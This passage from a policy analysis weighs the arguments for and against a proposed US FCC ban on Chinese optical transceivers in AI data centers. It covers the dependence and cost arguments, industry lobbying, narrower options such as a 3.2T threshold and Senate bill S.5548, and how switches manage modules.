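Supporters nevertheless treat the listing as a reason for private companies to act. The House Select Committee on China's *American Companies, Governments Should Cut Ties with New Pentagon-Listed Chinese Military Companies* is aimed well beyond defense contractors. FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) quotes the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, calling the designations "a warning to American businesses" and to all levels of government. The committee later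 said that a Pentagon-listed company such as Innolight "should not be wiring America's data centres."

The listing supports part of the security argument because it is an official judgment that Innolight has links to the Chinese military or defense industry. However, it is not a finding that Innolight's modules are dangerous, so it does not meet the requirement for a Covered List entry. The committee's argument also applies less easily to Eoptolink, which is not listed.

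### Dependence on one country's factories

The argument about dependence applies even if no module is compromised. If Beijing stopped exporting transceivers, or Chinese factories closed for some other reason, American operators could not finish new data centers on schedule. The Department of Commerce's *Assessment of the Critical Supply Chains* (2022) found this kind of weakness in information and communications technology: "overreliance on single-source and single-region suppliers."

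*China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, applies the argument to transceivers. It was published on 20 May, before the Pentagon listing and the first report of the FCC draft. It says that eight of the world's ten largest suppliers are Chinese, and that two of them, Innolight and Eoptolink, together supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centers. Caixin's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026) reports that the two companies hold over 60% of the market for modules of 800G and above.

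The foundation estimates that one cluster built on Nvidia's GB200, a system that combines AI chips and processors, needs nearly 18,500 transceivers. At two to six transceivers per chip, a cluster that size would have roughly 3,100 to 9,250 chips. The foundation also says a typical AI data center has millions of transceivers, which is harder to accept because one million would supply about 54 such clusters. The dependence exists even if that figure is too high. Energy providers, telecom carriers and ordinary businesses use the same suppliers, so a cutoff would affect much more than AI.

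According to Reuters, the foundation conceded that the American companies Coherent and Lumentum have competing technology but lack the scale to replace Chinese vendors. Supporters of a ban can cite this shortage as proof of dependence on those vendors, while opponents can cite it as a reason not to ban the modules. They disagree over whether a restriction would lead companies to build the missing capacity before operators needed it.

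Industry warnings about a ban also strengthen the case for one. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which opposes the ban, told Reuters that AI chips already purchased could sit unused without transceivers to connect them. A Chinese export cutoff would have the same effect, and Beijing could impose it without the notice or exemptions that an American rule might include. In February, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term, called it "ironic" that Washington was trying to escape China's leverage over rare earths while letting Beijing gain new leverage in data centers and AI.

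Whether China would use that leverage is less certain. The foundation's own figures show that Innolight earned 87% of its 2024 revenue outside China and Eoptolink 78%, most of it in North America. An export ban would severely damage two of China's most successful technology companies, but Beijing, not the companies, would decide whether to impose one. Sobolik points to China's halt of rare earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and to its more recent mineral controls against the United States. These cases show that Beijing will sacrifice export sales for political ends. But rare earths are a far smaller business than AI optics, so the cases do not show that it would accept losses on this scale.

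Supporters also argue that dependence grows if the government waits. Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for a secure ecosystem "from the very beginning of each supply chain" in a letter asking Commerce to examine several technology sectors (Moolenaar and Mast 2025). A ban on new Chinese models could assure other manufacturers of customers for the next generation of transceivers. Cignal AI, an optical equipment research firm, doubts that this assurance would be enough, because contract manufacturers would need to make massive investments and trust that Washington would not change the rules again within six months. They have reason to doubt that, since the administration had shelved one set of data center restrictions only months earlier.

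The dependence and security arguments also support different remedies. Innolight and other Chinese vendors have been adding capacity in Thailand and Indonesia, according to Cignal AI. Buying modules made there reduces reliance on factories in China, but does little to address the concern that Beijing could give orders to the factories' owners.

### Acting before removal becomes expensive

Reuters reported that China hawks in the administration wanted to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei, whose equipment was already deeply embedded in American telecom networks when the government moved against it. Many small and rural carriers had bought Huawei or ZTE gear because it was cheap. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 to help them replace it, but that was far too little, and it added $3.08 billion in December 2024. Carriers had to keep running equipment the government considered a threat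 while they waited for the money.

FDD's *New Congressional Investigation Alleges Banned Chinese Firms Never Left Domestic Networks* (2026) gives a more recent example of how hard removal can be. It describes a Select Committee investigation, released on 4 August, in which the committee alleges that China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom kept equipment and other operations in the United States despite FCC bans. The case supports the claim that a ban does not by itself remove what is already there. However, it involves companies running their own networks, whereas an American data center operator owns and controls the transceivers it has bought.

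Cignal AI calls the Huawei comparison "spurious." It says transceivers, unlike Huawei's equipment, have no outside management connection, and that operators manage them through non-Chinese switches. It also says only about $150 million of Huawei equipment was ever deployed in the United States, while all the hyperscalers use the transceivers that a ban might cover.

The point about management connections weakens the comparison as an argument about spying. The $150 million figure does less to weaken the argument about cost, and may even strengthen it. Congress has committed about $5 billion to replacing equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the program covers more than Huawei's products and some carriers had to rebuild large parts of their networks. But they suggest that removing equipment can cost many times its original purchase price.

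The amount of Chinese optical equipment is also far larger than the amount of Huawei gear. Cignal AI estimates that Innolight earned $2.6 billion from optical components for data communications in the first quarter of 2026, and that US hyperscalers account for over 60% of its business. If that share applies to the quarter, Innolight sold them about $1.6 billion of equipment in three months, roughly ten times Cignal AI's figure for all the Huawei gear ever deployed in the US. Some of those modules will have gone to data centers abroad, but not enough to close the gap.

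Removing a transceiver is much easier than removing a cell tower's radio equipment. A technician can pull the module out of its socket and insert another, if a compatible one is available. The main burdens of a forced removal would therefore be buying replacement modules and waiting for them, rather than the labor. Operators also buy new modules when they move to faster networks, so a ban on new models could gradually reduce the Chinese share without forcing anyone to remove working equipment.

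It is too late to act early on 800G modules. Sobolik's example of early action is memory chips, where he puts one Chinese maker at 6% of the world market for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and another at 11% for NAND, which stores data. Chinese transceiver makers, by contrast, already dominate their market. The argument for acting early is much stronger for 3.2T modules, which no one yet ships in large numbers. The pace of construction also strengthens the argument. The Standard cites a forecast by the real estate firm Jones Lang LaSalle that US data center capacity will grow by nearly 120% by 2030, so more than half of that year's capacity would be new.

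Mahapatra considered the reported focus on new models a compromise "generous enough to mute the hyperscaler objection" because it would protect equipment already in use. Microsoft and other companies nevertheless lobbied against the plan.

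## The case against a ban

Microsoft and the other companies told the administration that a ban would slow data center construction and could irreparably damage the US lead over China in AI, according to the Reuters story on AsiaOne. The companies argue that without Chinese modules, cloud companies could not connect all the AI chips they have already bought. The unconnected chips would sit idle, new data centers would open late, and China would have time to catch up. There is good evidence that a ban would cause a shortage if it covers the modules operators install today, but little evidence that the resulting delays would let China catch up.

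### Chips without connections

John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has made this argument in public. He warned of unused chips and told Reuters that a ban threatened to "arguably grind" the rollout to a halt. Miller gave no figure for the chips companies have already bought, but the claim that they have bought many is easy to believe. Microsoft alone has 35 US data centers under construction and 134 more planned, according to the market intelligence company Cleanview.

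Market analysts broadly agree that other suppliers could not quickly fill the gap. Cignal AI's *FCC ban on new Chinese optical modules* (2026) estimates that a ban could affect roughly half of the world's module manufacturing capacity. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer and an obvious alternative, had already reported that shortages were holding its shipments below demand. In Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*, Jimmy Yu of the research firm Dell'Oro Group said he understood that transceivers were already in tight supply, so a disruption would raise prices sharply for every buyer. Yu specializes in optics for networks outside data centers, but Nader Henein of Gartner, quoted by Schuman, also expected higher costs, along with a limit on growth.

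The tariffs the administration introduced in 2025 explicitly excluded optical transceivers. This exclusion lends these warnings some support, and it is one reason Cignal AI doubted that the ban would happen.

The risk of a shortage would depend on which modules the FCC restricted. Existing 800G modules would stay on sale, at least at first, but any new variant would need its own authorization, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains. Opponents can reply that manufacturers revise their modules often. Cignal AI expects another round of cost reductions at 800G and many revisions to 1.6T modules, and it thinks the revised versions would count as new. If so, a ban on new models could restrict the supply of modules at the speeds operators are installing now.

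This part of the argument would not apply to a ban with a 3.2T threshold. Production of 3.2T modules should ramp up only in 2028, so companies cannot be relying on them to run the chips they have already bought. Miller's warning applies to a ban that covers 800G or 1.6T modules. Opponents could still argue that a 3.2T ban would delay clusters in 2028 and 2029, but other manufacturers would have about two years to prepare.

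Even a serious shortage need not leave whole chips unused. *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research predicted higher costs and lower utilization of AI chips. This is more plausible than Miller's scenario of chips waiting for connections, because an operator can build a network with less capacity between switches. An all-optical cluster of 100,000 chips with three tiers of switches needs up to 600,000 modules at full bandwidth, with 200,000 connecting the chips to their first switches and 400,000 connecting the switches to one another. Halving the capacity between switches would reduce the total to 400,000.

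Every chip in that cluster would still work, but chips on different first-tier switches might exchange data at only half speed when the network was busy. This would slow the training of large models most, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and have less effect on answering users' questions, because a small group of chips can often handle each request. An operator short of a third of its modules would therefore have a slower cluster, but would have to leave chips disconnected only if the shortage were larger.

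### From a shortage to a lost lead

In Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*, an anonymous equipment vendor gave the most alarming forecast of delay, saying that a ban "would effectively halt progress at all in-U.S. buildouts" and that nobody was making transceivers in the United States in any volume. A complete halt is very unlikely, however, because the reported draft would not require American production, would exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, and would leave existing Chinese models on sale.

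The other vendor expected either slower construction or more expensive modules. Sameh Boujelbene, also of Dell'Oro, told Fierce Network that the restrictions could slow construction while suppliers increased production and customers tested the replacements. Her forecast is more credible, but neither she nor the vendors estimated how long the delay would be.

Any estimate would have to allow for other causes of delay. Memory chips are also in short supply, and Amazon recently raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by $20 billion because of memory prices. Data center developers also face public opposition over energy costs and water use. A site already waiting for memory or electricity loses little if its transceivers are also late.

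The claim about China is the least supported. The trade groups and the first vendor all cite competition with China, but none estimates how much a delay would shrink the American lead. The Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026), a blog post from the trade association CCIA, argues that AI leadership requires networking equipment and other hardware as well as advanced models. That is true, but a short delay would matter much less than a long one, and the effect of either would depend on what China built in the meantime.

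Opponents could add that Chinese data centers might buy the modules American companies could no longer import, perhaps at lower prices. This would speed up Chinese AI development only if it was being held back by a shortage of modules rather than, for example, a shortage of AI chips.

### ITI's letter to the FCC

ITI wrote to the FCC on 13 August, nine days after Reuters first reported the draft. It asked the agency to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to the Covered List and warned that supply disruptions could affect data center deployment and American AI leadership.

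*FCC扰动再迎积极信号！光模块“一刀切”纳入限制清单概率进一步降低* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界 (JRJ), gave a fuller account, in which two Chinese brokerages summarized a report by the American trade publication Communications Daily. ITI wanted the Covered List to focus on companies and products with clear links to foreign adversaries, and especially opposed listing all foreign-made transceivers. That objection goes beyond the reported draft, which concerns Chinese modules, and makes more sense as a response to the FCC's listing of all foreign-made routers. ITI's president had criticized that listing in March, warning that it could raise the cost of internet connections.

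ITI asked that, if the FCC did act on transceivers, it consult the industry first and target specific companies already on the Covered List. The second request was a very small concession. Neither Innolight nor Eoptolink was on the list, so American companies could have kept buying new models from both.

ITI's members have different reasons to oppose a ban. Amazon, Google and Microsoft need modules for their data centers, while Nvidia and AMD sell the AI chips that those modules connect. OpenAI and Anthropic need the computing capacity. Broadcom sells chips to Chinese module makers and would lose some of that business if those companies sold less in the US.

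GF Securities and Industrial Securities concluded that the letter had made a blanket listing less likely. Both brokerages were also recommending shares in Chinese optics companies, including Innolight and Eoptolink. The letter is weak evidence for their conclusion, because ITI had already opposed the router listing and the FCC would almost certainly have expected it to oppose another. Reuters's sources said in November that the agency was still working on the ban.

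### The September filings

INCOMPAS and CCIA filed comments with the FCC in September on the agency's proposals for equipment authorization in general. Neither group's announcement of its comments mentions transceivers.

INCOMPAS (2026) represents companies that build and operate communications networks, cloud facilities and data centers. Staci Pies, a senior vice president at the group, warned that delays in obtaining equipment can slow construction, and that broad or ambiguous rules can exclude trusted products without improving security much. The group also objected to making applicants liable for information about distant suppliers that the applicants cannot verify.

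INCOMPAS argues that section 302 of the Communications Act gives the FCC authority over radio interference, but no general power to regulate the origin of every component in a device. It wants the agency to implement the findings of designated national security bodies without expanding them. This argument does not rule out a ban on Chinese transceivers, because if one of those bodies made a finding about them, the FCC could list them as INCOMPAS recommends.

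CCIA's position is also compatible with a ban limited to Chinese transceivers. In announcing its comments, CCIA (2026) urged the FCC to focus on foreign adversaries instead of restricting products simply because they were made abroad.

### CCIA's cost study

With its comments, CCIA released a cost study by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, titled *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC’s 2026 Covered List Regime*. The study covers the FCC's wider Covered List policy, which includes listings of foreign-made drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots. Transceivers were not on the list, so the study's figures are not estimates of what a transceiver ban would cost. The main figures appear in the study's summary and in CCIA (2026), the announcement of its release.

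| Measures included | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Listings based on foreign production | About $4.4 billion over five years |
| All the 2026 Covered List actions | $5.3 billion over five years |
| The same actions plus the FCC's proposed rules | About $7.7 billion |
| Only the rules the FCC adopted on 22 July, by the agency's own estimate | $489 million |

CCIA says the FCC's figure substantially understates the cost of the wider policy, but the FCC was estimating the cost of one set of rules, and it published its figure five days before inverters and robots went on the list. Without the listings based on foreign production, CCIA's estimate falls from $5.3 billion to about $0.9 billion, which is still nearly twice the FCC's figure.

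Wagener also compared the present policy with one that would bar production only in adversary countries. The narrower policy would save $4.3 billion and keep the existing bans on named companies. If that saving comes entirely from the $4.4 billion cost of production-based listings, restricting adversary countries alone would cost about $100 million. By CCIA's figures, then, nearly all the cost comes from excluding friendly countries, which the reported transceiver draft would largely avoid.

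The study does not show that a transceiver ban would be equally cheap, and it gives no useful estimate of the ban's cost, high or low. Restricting Chinese products costs little when factories elsewhere can supply enough substitutes, but the analysts mainly warn that those factories cannot do so for transceivers.

### Private lobbying and public silence

The companies with the most to lose have mostly left the public argument to their trade groups. Microsoft and a few other firms raised their concerns directly with White House science and security staff weeks after the first Reuters report. The meetings became public only in November, when anonymous sources disclosed them. Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters.

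The two equipment vendors also spoke anonymously, and Fierce Network described networking vendors as "silent in public." Companies have reason to keep quiet because the Pentagon lists Innolight as a Chinese military company, and defending access to its products would invite criticism from Congress. Private lobbying also lets a company oppose the administration without embarrassing it.

The secrecy makes the warnings harder to judge. Hyperscalers know how many Chinese modules they have in stock and on order, and which other suppliers they have tested. The accounts of their lobbying include none of this information, which would help show whether a ban would cause a brief disruption or a long delay.

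The vendors worried most about the ban's scope. They did not know whether it would cover only finished modules or also the parts inside them, or whether it would apply only to Innolight and Eoptolink or to every company with Chinese ties. The first vendor was especially worried about lasers, most of which it said "come through China." But Cignal AI reports that most high-end lasers are made elsewhere. The vendor may have meant all lasers, including cheaper ones. The difference matters because a ban on Chinese lasers would affect many modules assembled in other countries.

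The vendors would also pay much of the cost of moving production. The second vendor feared that it would be forced to manufacture in the United States and that its equipment would then be "priced out of competition." Both opposed tariffs and wanted incentives for domestic investment.

The second vendor pointed to the government's $42.5 billion broadband program, which requires recipients to buy certain American-made equipment. Officials had asked vendors what they could realistically make in the United States, and vendors knew customers would pay more for it. The vendors might therefore accept some restrictions if the government helped create a market for replacements.

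| Opponent or critic | How they made their case | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Private meetings at the White House | Buys equipment for its data centers |
| ITI | Letter to the FCC and comments to Reuters | Represents cloud companies, chipmakers and AI developers |
| INCOMPAS | FCC filing on broader rules | Represents network and data center operators |
| CCIA | FCC filing and cost study on broader rules | Represents technology companies; its members have included Amazon, Google and Meta |
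| Two equipment vendors | Anonymous interviews | Could face higher production costs, or benefit from subsidies |
| Cignal AI, Dell'Oro and Counterpoint | Research notes and interviews | Sell market research |

These interests are a reason to ask for figures, but they do not make the warnings false. Companies that buy modules are in a good position to know whether they could find enough elsewhere. The research firms, which have less direct interest in the outcome, also expect a shortage.

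### Smaller buyers and the rush to stock up

A ban may hurt some other companies more than hyperscalers, and much of the harm could fall on companies that have little to do with the AI race. Irina Tsukerman, one of the consultants quoted by Schuman, said hyperscalers can negotiate directly with manufacturers, secure long-term supply and approve several vendors for the same part. Ordinary businesses and regional data center operators often rely on distributors that sell cheaper Chinese products. Aman Mahapatra expected a business building its own AI cluster to lose out to Microsoft and Meta when competing for the same modules. The first equipment vendor feared that broadband and wireless companies would face the same problem.

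The two consultants disagreed about the security risk, so they gave buyers different advice. Tsukerman wanted buyers to look more closely at who writes a module's firmware, who the subcontractors are and how updates reach the device. Mahapatra thought security chiefs who moved money from software supply chains and identity attacks to transceivers would be "responding to headlines rather than risk."

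Mahapatra nevertheless advised businesses to secure optical supplies for everything they planned to build through 2028. He considered a ban quite likely because the FCC had already used the same method on other products. He also warned that when a government announces a ban before it takes effect, panic buying uses up the capacity of non-Chinese suppliers. The FCC reportedly plans to make its measure effective on publication, but buyers already learned of the plan from the leak in August. A rush to stock up could raise prices even if the FCC never adopts the ban.

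Others in the same article doubted that a ban would improve security. Flavio Villanustre, the security chief at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, preferred requiring testing and quality controls. He warned that China and Taiwan together make 80% to 85% of the world's semiconductors, though a ban on Chinese transceivers would not stop imports of Taiwanese chips. The technology analyst Carmi Levy argued that banning Huawei and ZTE had not made Canada safer. That claim would be hard to prove or disprove, because no one can observe the attacks a ban might have prevented.

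### The share-price reaction

Investors took the first report as bad news for Chinese suppliers and good news for their North American competitors. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% on 5 August according to the *South China Morning Post*, or 14% according to Bloomberg. Eoptolink's shares also fell. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) put Chinese suppliers' total loss at US$19.1 billion. *U.S. Drafts Ban on Chinese Optical Modules, Exposing Mutual Supply Chain Risks* (Caixin Global, 2026) reported that North American suppliers' shares rose sharply.

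The gains seem to conflict with Cignal AI's view that no one would benefit from a ban in the short term. Investors may have expected North American suppliers to win new customers eventually, or to charge more for scarce modules right away. Higher prices would benefit those suppliers' shareholders, but American data center operators would then be paying for the ban, as opponents have warned.

Innolight's shares fell only modestly for a company that does over 60% of its business with US hyperscalers. If investors had been certain it would lose all those sales, the shares would probably have fallen much further. Many must have doubted that the ban would happen, or expected Innolight to keep selling its existing models. The research firm TrendForce was also cautious, I-Connect007 reported, and thought it was too early to treat the proposal as a comprehensive ban.

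## The case for a narrower restriction

Some proposals would restrict Chinese transceivers without suddenly cutting off the modules American data centers are installing now. The FCC could ban only the next generation, Congress could limit the restriction to sensitive federal systems, or the government could help pay for replacement factories.

| Design | What it would restrict | When it would start to matter | Who has raised it |
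|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2T threshold | Chinese modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second | 2028 | Administration officials, according to Morgan Stanley and two of Reuters's sources |
| Limit on government use | Federal purchases for national security systems | Late 2031 at the earliest | Four senators |
| Ban with support for production | Depends on the ban | Depends on how fast factories open | An industry analyst and two equipment vendors, all anonymous |

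### A ban that starts at 3.2T

No official has publicly defended the 3.2T threshold. The main arguments for it, from the Reuters story on AsiaOne, are that it could avoid antagonizing American companies and Beijing and would give American optical companies time to expand.

Cignal AI and Morgan Stanley both expect large-scale 3.2T production no earlier than 2028, and Morgan Stanley expects widespread installation only in 2029. A rule published at the end of 2026 would therefore stop almost no shipments in 2027 and relatively few in 2028. Operators would have about two years before they needed non-Chinese 3.2T modules in large numbers.

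That may be just enough time to change suppliers. A switch usually takes 18 to 24 months, from first tests through small batches to large-scale use, according to an October commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu), *美国参议员提案限制中国光收发器在国家安全系统使用，光模块板块暴跌* (2026). An operator that began in January 2027 would finish between July 2028 and January 2029. But it could not begin until the new supplier had a working 3.2T module to test, and the fastest lanes for such modules are still largely in development.

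The two years would also help manufacturers outside China, because no Chinese company yet has a large 3.2T business for them to displace. But these manufacturers would still need to trust that the rule would last. Most of its effect would come after January 2029, when a new president takes office and could reverse it before new factories had paid for themselves.

A speed threshold would be easier to apply than a ban on "new models." The FCC would not have to decide whether a cheaper revision of an 800G module counted as new, because all 800G and 1.6T modules would remain lawful. A customs officer could check a module's rated speed more easily than its authorization date, because a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity leaves no public record of that date.

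The FCC would have to word the threshold carefully. A rule that began at 3.2T would not cover the 2.4T modules in a Google project that Innolight has said it is taking part in, according to Cignal AI. Nor would it cover a 1.6T module built from four 400-gigabit lanes, the same advanced lanes that a 3.2T module would use. A rule that applied to any module above 1.6T, or any lane above 200 gigabits, would cover both. Operators could still buy Chinese 1.6T modules and use two in place of each 3.2T module, but they would need twice as many sockets.

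#### Objections from supporters of a full ban

The threshold makes little sense as a defense against spying, because slower modules run firmware too. A security agency could more easily base its determination on the argument that the United States should not depend on Chinese factories for another generation of equipment.

Supporters of a full ban can also object that the most important purchases will happen before 2029. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and tied the need to act to the growth in data center construction. Under the threshold, operators could fill the data centers they build in 2027 and 2028 with Chinese modules. A module installed at the end of 2028 would still be running in late 2033 if it stayed in service for five years.

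Those sales would also help Chinese companies pay to develop faster modules. Innolight's revenue rose 182% and its net profit 242% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to 虎嗅. Even if Innolight could not sell 3.2T modules in the United States, it could use the money to compete for customers elsewhere.

These objections are strongest for people who mainly fear sabotage, because the threshold would not affect modules already in use or on order. They are weaker for people who mainly fear a Chinese export cutoff, because an immediate ban would itself cause some of the shortage they want to prevent, while the threshold would give other suppliers time to build capacity first.

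#### Why Beijing might tolerate it

A 3.2T threshold would take almost no current sales from Innolight or Eoptolink, so it would be easier to reconcile with the US-China trade truce. It would also give the two governments about two years to bargain over the rule before it cost Chinese companies much money.

Beijing could still object to a narrower restriction as soon as the FCC published it. Cignal AI expects Innolight to be a leading maker of 3.2T modules and says a ban limited to new modules would "certainly" have a material effect on the company or the wider market. The possibility that a trade deal would lift the restriction would also make it less useful to American manufacturers, who would be reluctant to build factories for a market that might reopen to Chinese suppliers.

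### The Senate bill on federal systems

S.5548, introduced in the Senate in late September 2026, would restrict federal purchases but not private ones. Its sponsors are Republicans Dave McCormick and John Cornyn and Democrats John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego. Its title, roughly translated from the Chinese version in 虎嗅, is the Protecting National Security Systems from Chinese Optical Transceivers Act.

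The Russian security news site SecurityLab, in *Знаете, кто делает две трети оптики для мировых дата-центров?* (2026), describes the bill's main provisions:

- Federal agencies could not buy transceivers made by Innolight, Eoptolink or their subsidiaries and affiliates for national security systems.
- The ban would extend to devices that contain those companies' firmware, software or components.
- The commerce and defense secretaries could add other manufacturers that they consider linked to adversary states.
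- The Commerce Department would have to assess available manufacturing capacity and draw up a plan for an alternative supply chain.
- Agencies could get temporary, renewable waivers when no suitable replacement existed.

The ban would cover products the named companies make at their factories in Thailand and Indonesia. It would also cover an Innolight module that an American company sold under its own brand. Other Chinese manufacturers, such as HG Genuine, would be unaffected unless one of the secretaries added them.

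The bill's sponsors argue in a news release that reprogrammable firmware in the transceivers creates a security risk, and that no government-wide ban keeps them out of sensitive systems even though Innolight is on the Pentagon's 1260H list (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used*, 2026). The bill would also cover Eoptolink, which the Pentagon did not list.

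The bill would extend the 2023 defense authorization act's ban on certain Chinese semiconductors, which names the chipmakers SMIC, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies. Congress passed that act in December 2022 but delayed the ban until December 2027, and S.5548 includes the same five-year delay. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, agencies could keep buying Chinese transceivers until the end of 2031, almost three years after 3.2T modules are due to enter widespread use.

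The bill is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. SecurityLab reported on 27 September that the Senate had referred the bill to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, a routine early step.

#### How much the bill would protect

Citi, quoted by Huxiu (虎嗅), said national security systems account for a tiny part of the transceiver market. It also said investors generally believed that neither Innolight nor Eoptolink was deeply involved in supplying the American military or intelligence agencies. The bill would therefore cost the two companies very little, but it would also remove few Chinese modules from sensitive networks. It would mainly stop agencies from buying more later.

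The bill is well suited to protecting classified networks, because the government would pay more or wait longer only where a breach would do the most harm. It does little to address wider fears about AI infrastructure. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026) reports that supporters think Beijing could use the devices to disrupt access to American AI tools and the cloud. Most of those services run in commercial data centers, which the bill would not cover. The title of Gallego's news release, as carried by Targeted News Service, is misleading on this point because it refers to preventing the use of Chinese transceivers "in the United States."

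The sponsors also have local reasons to favor American suppliers. McCormick said the bill would give companies and workers in Pennsylvania a chance to build more of the technology. Coherent has its headquarters there and makes indium phosphide chips in Texas, Cornyn's state.

Shares in Chinese suppliers fell sharply even though the bill would barely affect their sales. On 28 September, the first trading day after a Chinese holiday, Innolight, Eoptolink and the component maker TFC Optical lost more than 170 billion yuan (roughly US$24 billion) in market value, according to 虎嗅. That is more than the US$19.1 billion that Chinese suppliers lost after the first report of the FCC draft. The commentary attributes the fall to profit-taking after a long rise in the shares and to uncertainty about policy, which is a more plausible explanation than a sudden drop in expected revenue.

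#### Whether it could spread to commercial clouds

虎嗅 warns that Congress or the administration could later widen the definition of a national security system to include commercial clouds. The semiconductor law already lets an interagency council add to the list of systems the law covers, and S.5548 might work the same way. But a data center that serves ordinary customers would be hard to describe as a national security system. The boundary is less clear for the separate cloud regions that Amazon and Microsoft run for classified government work.

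Congress has a more direct way to widen a procurement ban. The defense authorization act for 2019 barred agencies from contracting with companies that use Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. A similar clause for transceivers would force Amazon, Microsoft and Google to choose between their Chinese suppliers and their federal contracts. The published accounts of S.5548 do not suggest that it contains such a clause.

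A related provision of the House's annual defense bill would apply to "optical fiber." In June, Representative Nick Begich's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed applying it to "covered telecommunications hardware" instead. That would include transceivers only if the bill's definition of the new term covers them.

A week later, Representatives Gus Bilirakis and Darren Soto introduced the FIREWALL Act, which would stop recipients of federal telecommunications funding from spending it on fiber-optic cable from countries of concern (Bilirakis's office, *Bilirakis, Soto Introduce Bill to Protect America's Telecommunications Networks from Foreign Adversaries*, 2026). The bill does not cover transceivers. A version that did could affect rural broadband companies but would have little effect on hyperscalers, which mostly build data centers with their own money.

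### Pairing a ban with support for factories

An anonymous industry analyst told Fierce Network that the right policy would combine a ban with incentives to manufacture in the United States. To address the shortage, the government would pay for some of the missing capacity as it closed the market to Chinese suppliers.

The two equipment vendors in the same article explained why a ban alone might not bring production to the United States. Much of the skilled workforce is in Southeast Asia, and the supply chain serves factories in Malaysia and China. A company that opened an American factory would have to train workers and either import components or persuade its suppliers to move. Both vendors estimated that setting up a rushed operation would take two to three years and that moving the whole supply chain could take five to ten.

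Price is another obstacle. The first vendor said customers expect to pay 5% to 7% more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expect the premium to be closer to 25%. That leaves a gap of $180 to $200 on a module that would otherwise cost $1,000. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips might need 200,000 to 600,000 modules, for a total gap of $36 million to $120 million. Hyperscalers could afford that, since the chips alone would cost billions, but even under a ban on Chinese modules they would have little reason to pay it if they could buy from Malaysia or Thailand instead.

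#### The broadband comparison

The second vendor cited the federal broadband program, known as BEAD, and its Build America, Buy America rules as a model. The vendor credited the program's success to consultation with manufacturers and an assured market at higher prices.

The government could easily repeat BEAD's consultation for transceivers, but not its guaranteed market. BEAD can impose conditions because the government is paying for the networks. A hyperscaler building a data center with its own money receives no grant to which the government could attach conditions. To guarantee a market, the government would have to subsidize the modules, offer tax credits to their buyers or require American production by law, which would go well beyond the reported draft.

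#### What Coherent's grant would pay for

As an example, the analyst cited the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and has supported the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's expansion in the United States. The government has begun to use the same law for optics. Coherent signed a letter of intent with the Commerce Department for up to $50 million to expand its indium phosphide plant in Texas, according to Electronics360's *FCC seeks to ban Chinese optical transceivers* (2026). The letter is preliminary, so Coherent may receive less or nothing.

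The $50 million grant is small for this purpose. TSMC's CHIPS Act award for its Arizona plants was up to $6.6 billion, more than 130 times as much. Cignal AI estimates that Innolight earns $50 million in less than two days from optical components for data communications.

It would also pay for the wrong part of the supply chain if the aim were to replace Chinese modules quickly. The Texas plant makes laser chips, and most high-end laser chips already come from outside China. Cignal AI says assembling and testing finished modules is the hardest part to expand. More laser chips would help, because they are scarce too, but they would not replace Innolight's assembly lines.

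Subsidies also risk paying companies for investments they would make anyway. The research firm TrendForce said in May 2026, three months before the first report of the FCC draft, that Coherent and Lumentum were already speeding up their expansion because of supply risks and political pressure. Subsidies would generate more new investment if the government reserved them for module assembly, or for factories that companies would not build without them. The FCC could add an incentive by offering Conditional Approvals to suppliers that agreed to move production.

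## Whether a transceiver could steal data or disable a data center

The full ban, the 3.2T threshold and the Senate bill all rest partly on the claim that a Chinese module could steal data, install malware or disrupt service. An ordinary 800G module is poorly suited to stealing data in bulk, and it could infect a switch only by exploiting a weakness elsewhere in the network. Cutting off a link is much easier, because the module already controls the laser.

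| Harm | What the module would need | What an ordinary module has |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data | Readable traffic, a way to select or store it, and a route out | All the traffic on its link, very little memory, and no outside connection of its own |
| Putting malware in the switch | A bug in the switch's software, or the ability to forge traffic | A slow management link that the switch controls |
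| Failing on command | A way to stop the link, and a trigger | Control of the laser, and firmware or chips that could hide a trigger |

### How a switch manages a module

Most fast modules follow the *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS) Revision 5.3* (2024), a standard from the optical networking industry group OIF. An OIF white paper (2025) shows the management connection as a pair of wires. The switch starts every exchange by reading or writing numbered locations in the module's memory. The module can signal that it needs attention, but it cannot write directly into the switch's memory. The wires typically carry at most about a million bits a second, so an 800G data path is around 800,000 times as fast.

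The command list from Xena Networks, a maker of network test equipment, shows how a firmware update works. The switch sends the firmware in blocks, marks the download as complete, tells the module to run the new version, and then commits that version so the module keeps using it after a restart. In a seminar, OIF (2024) described firmware upgrades as the most common use of this messaging system.

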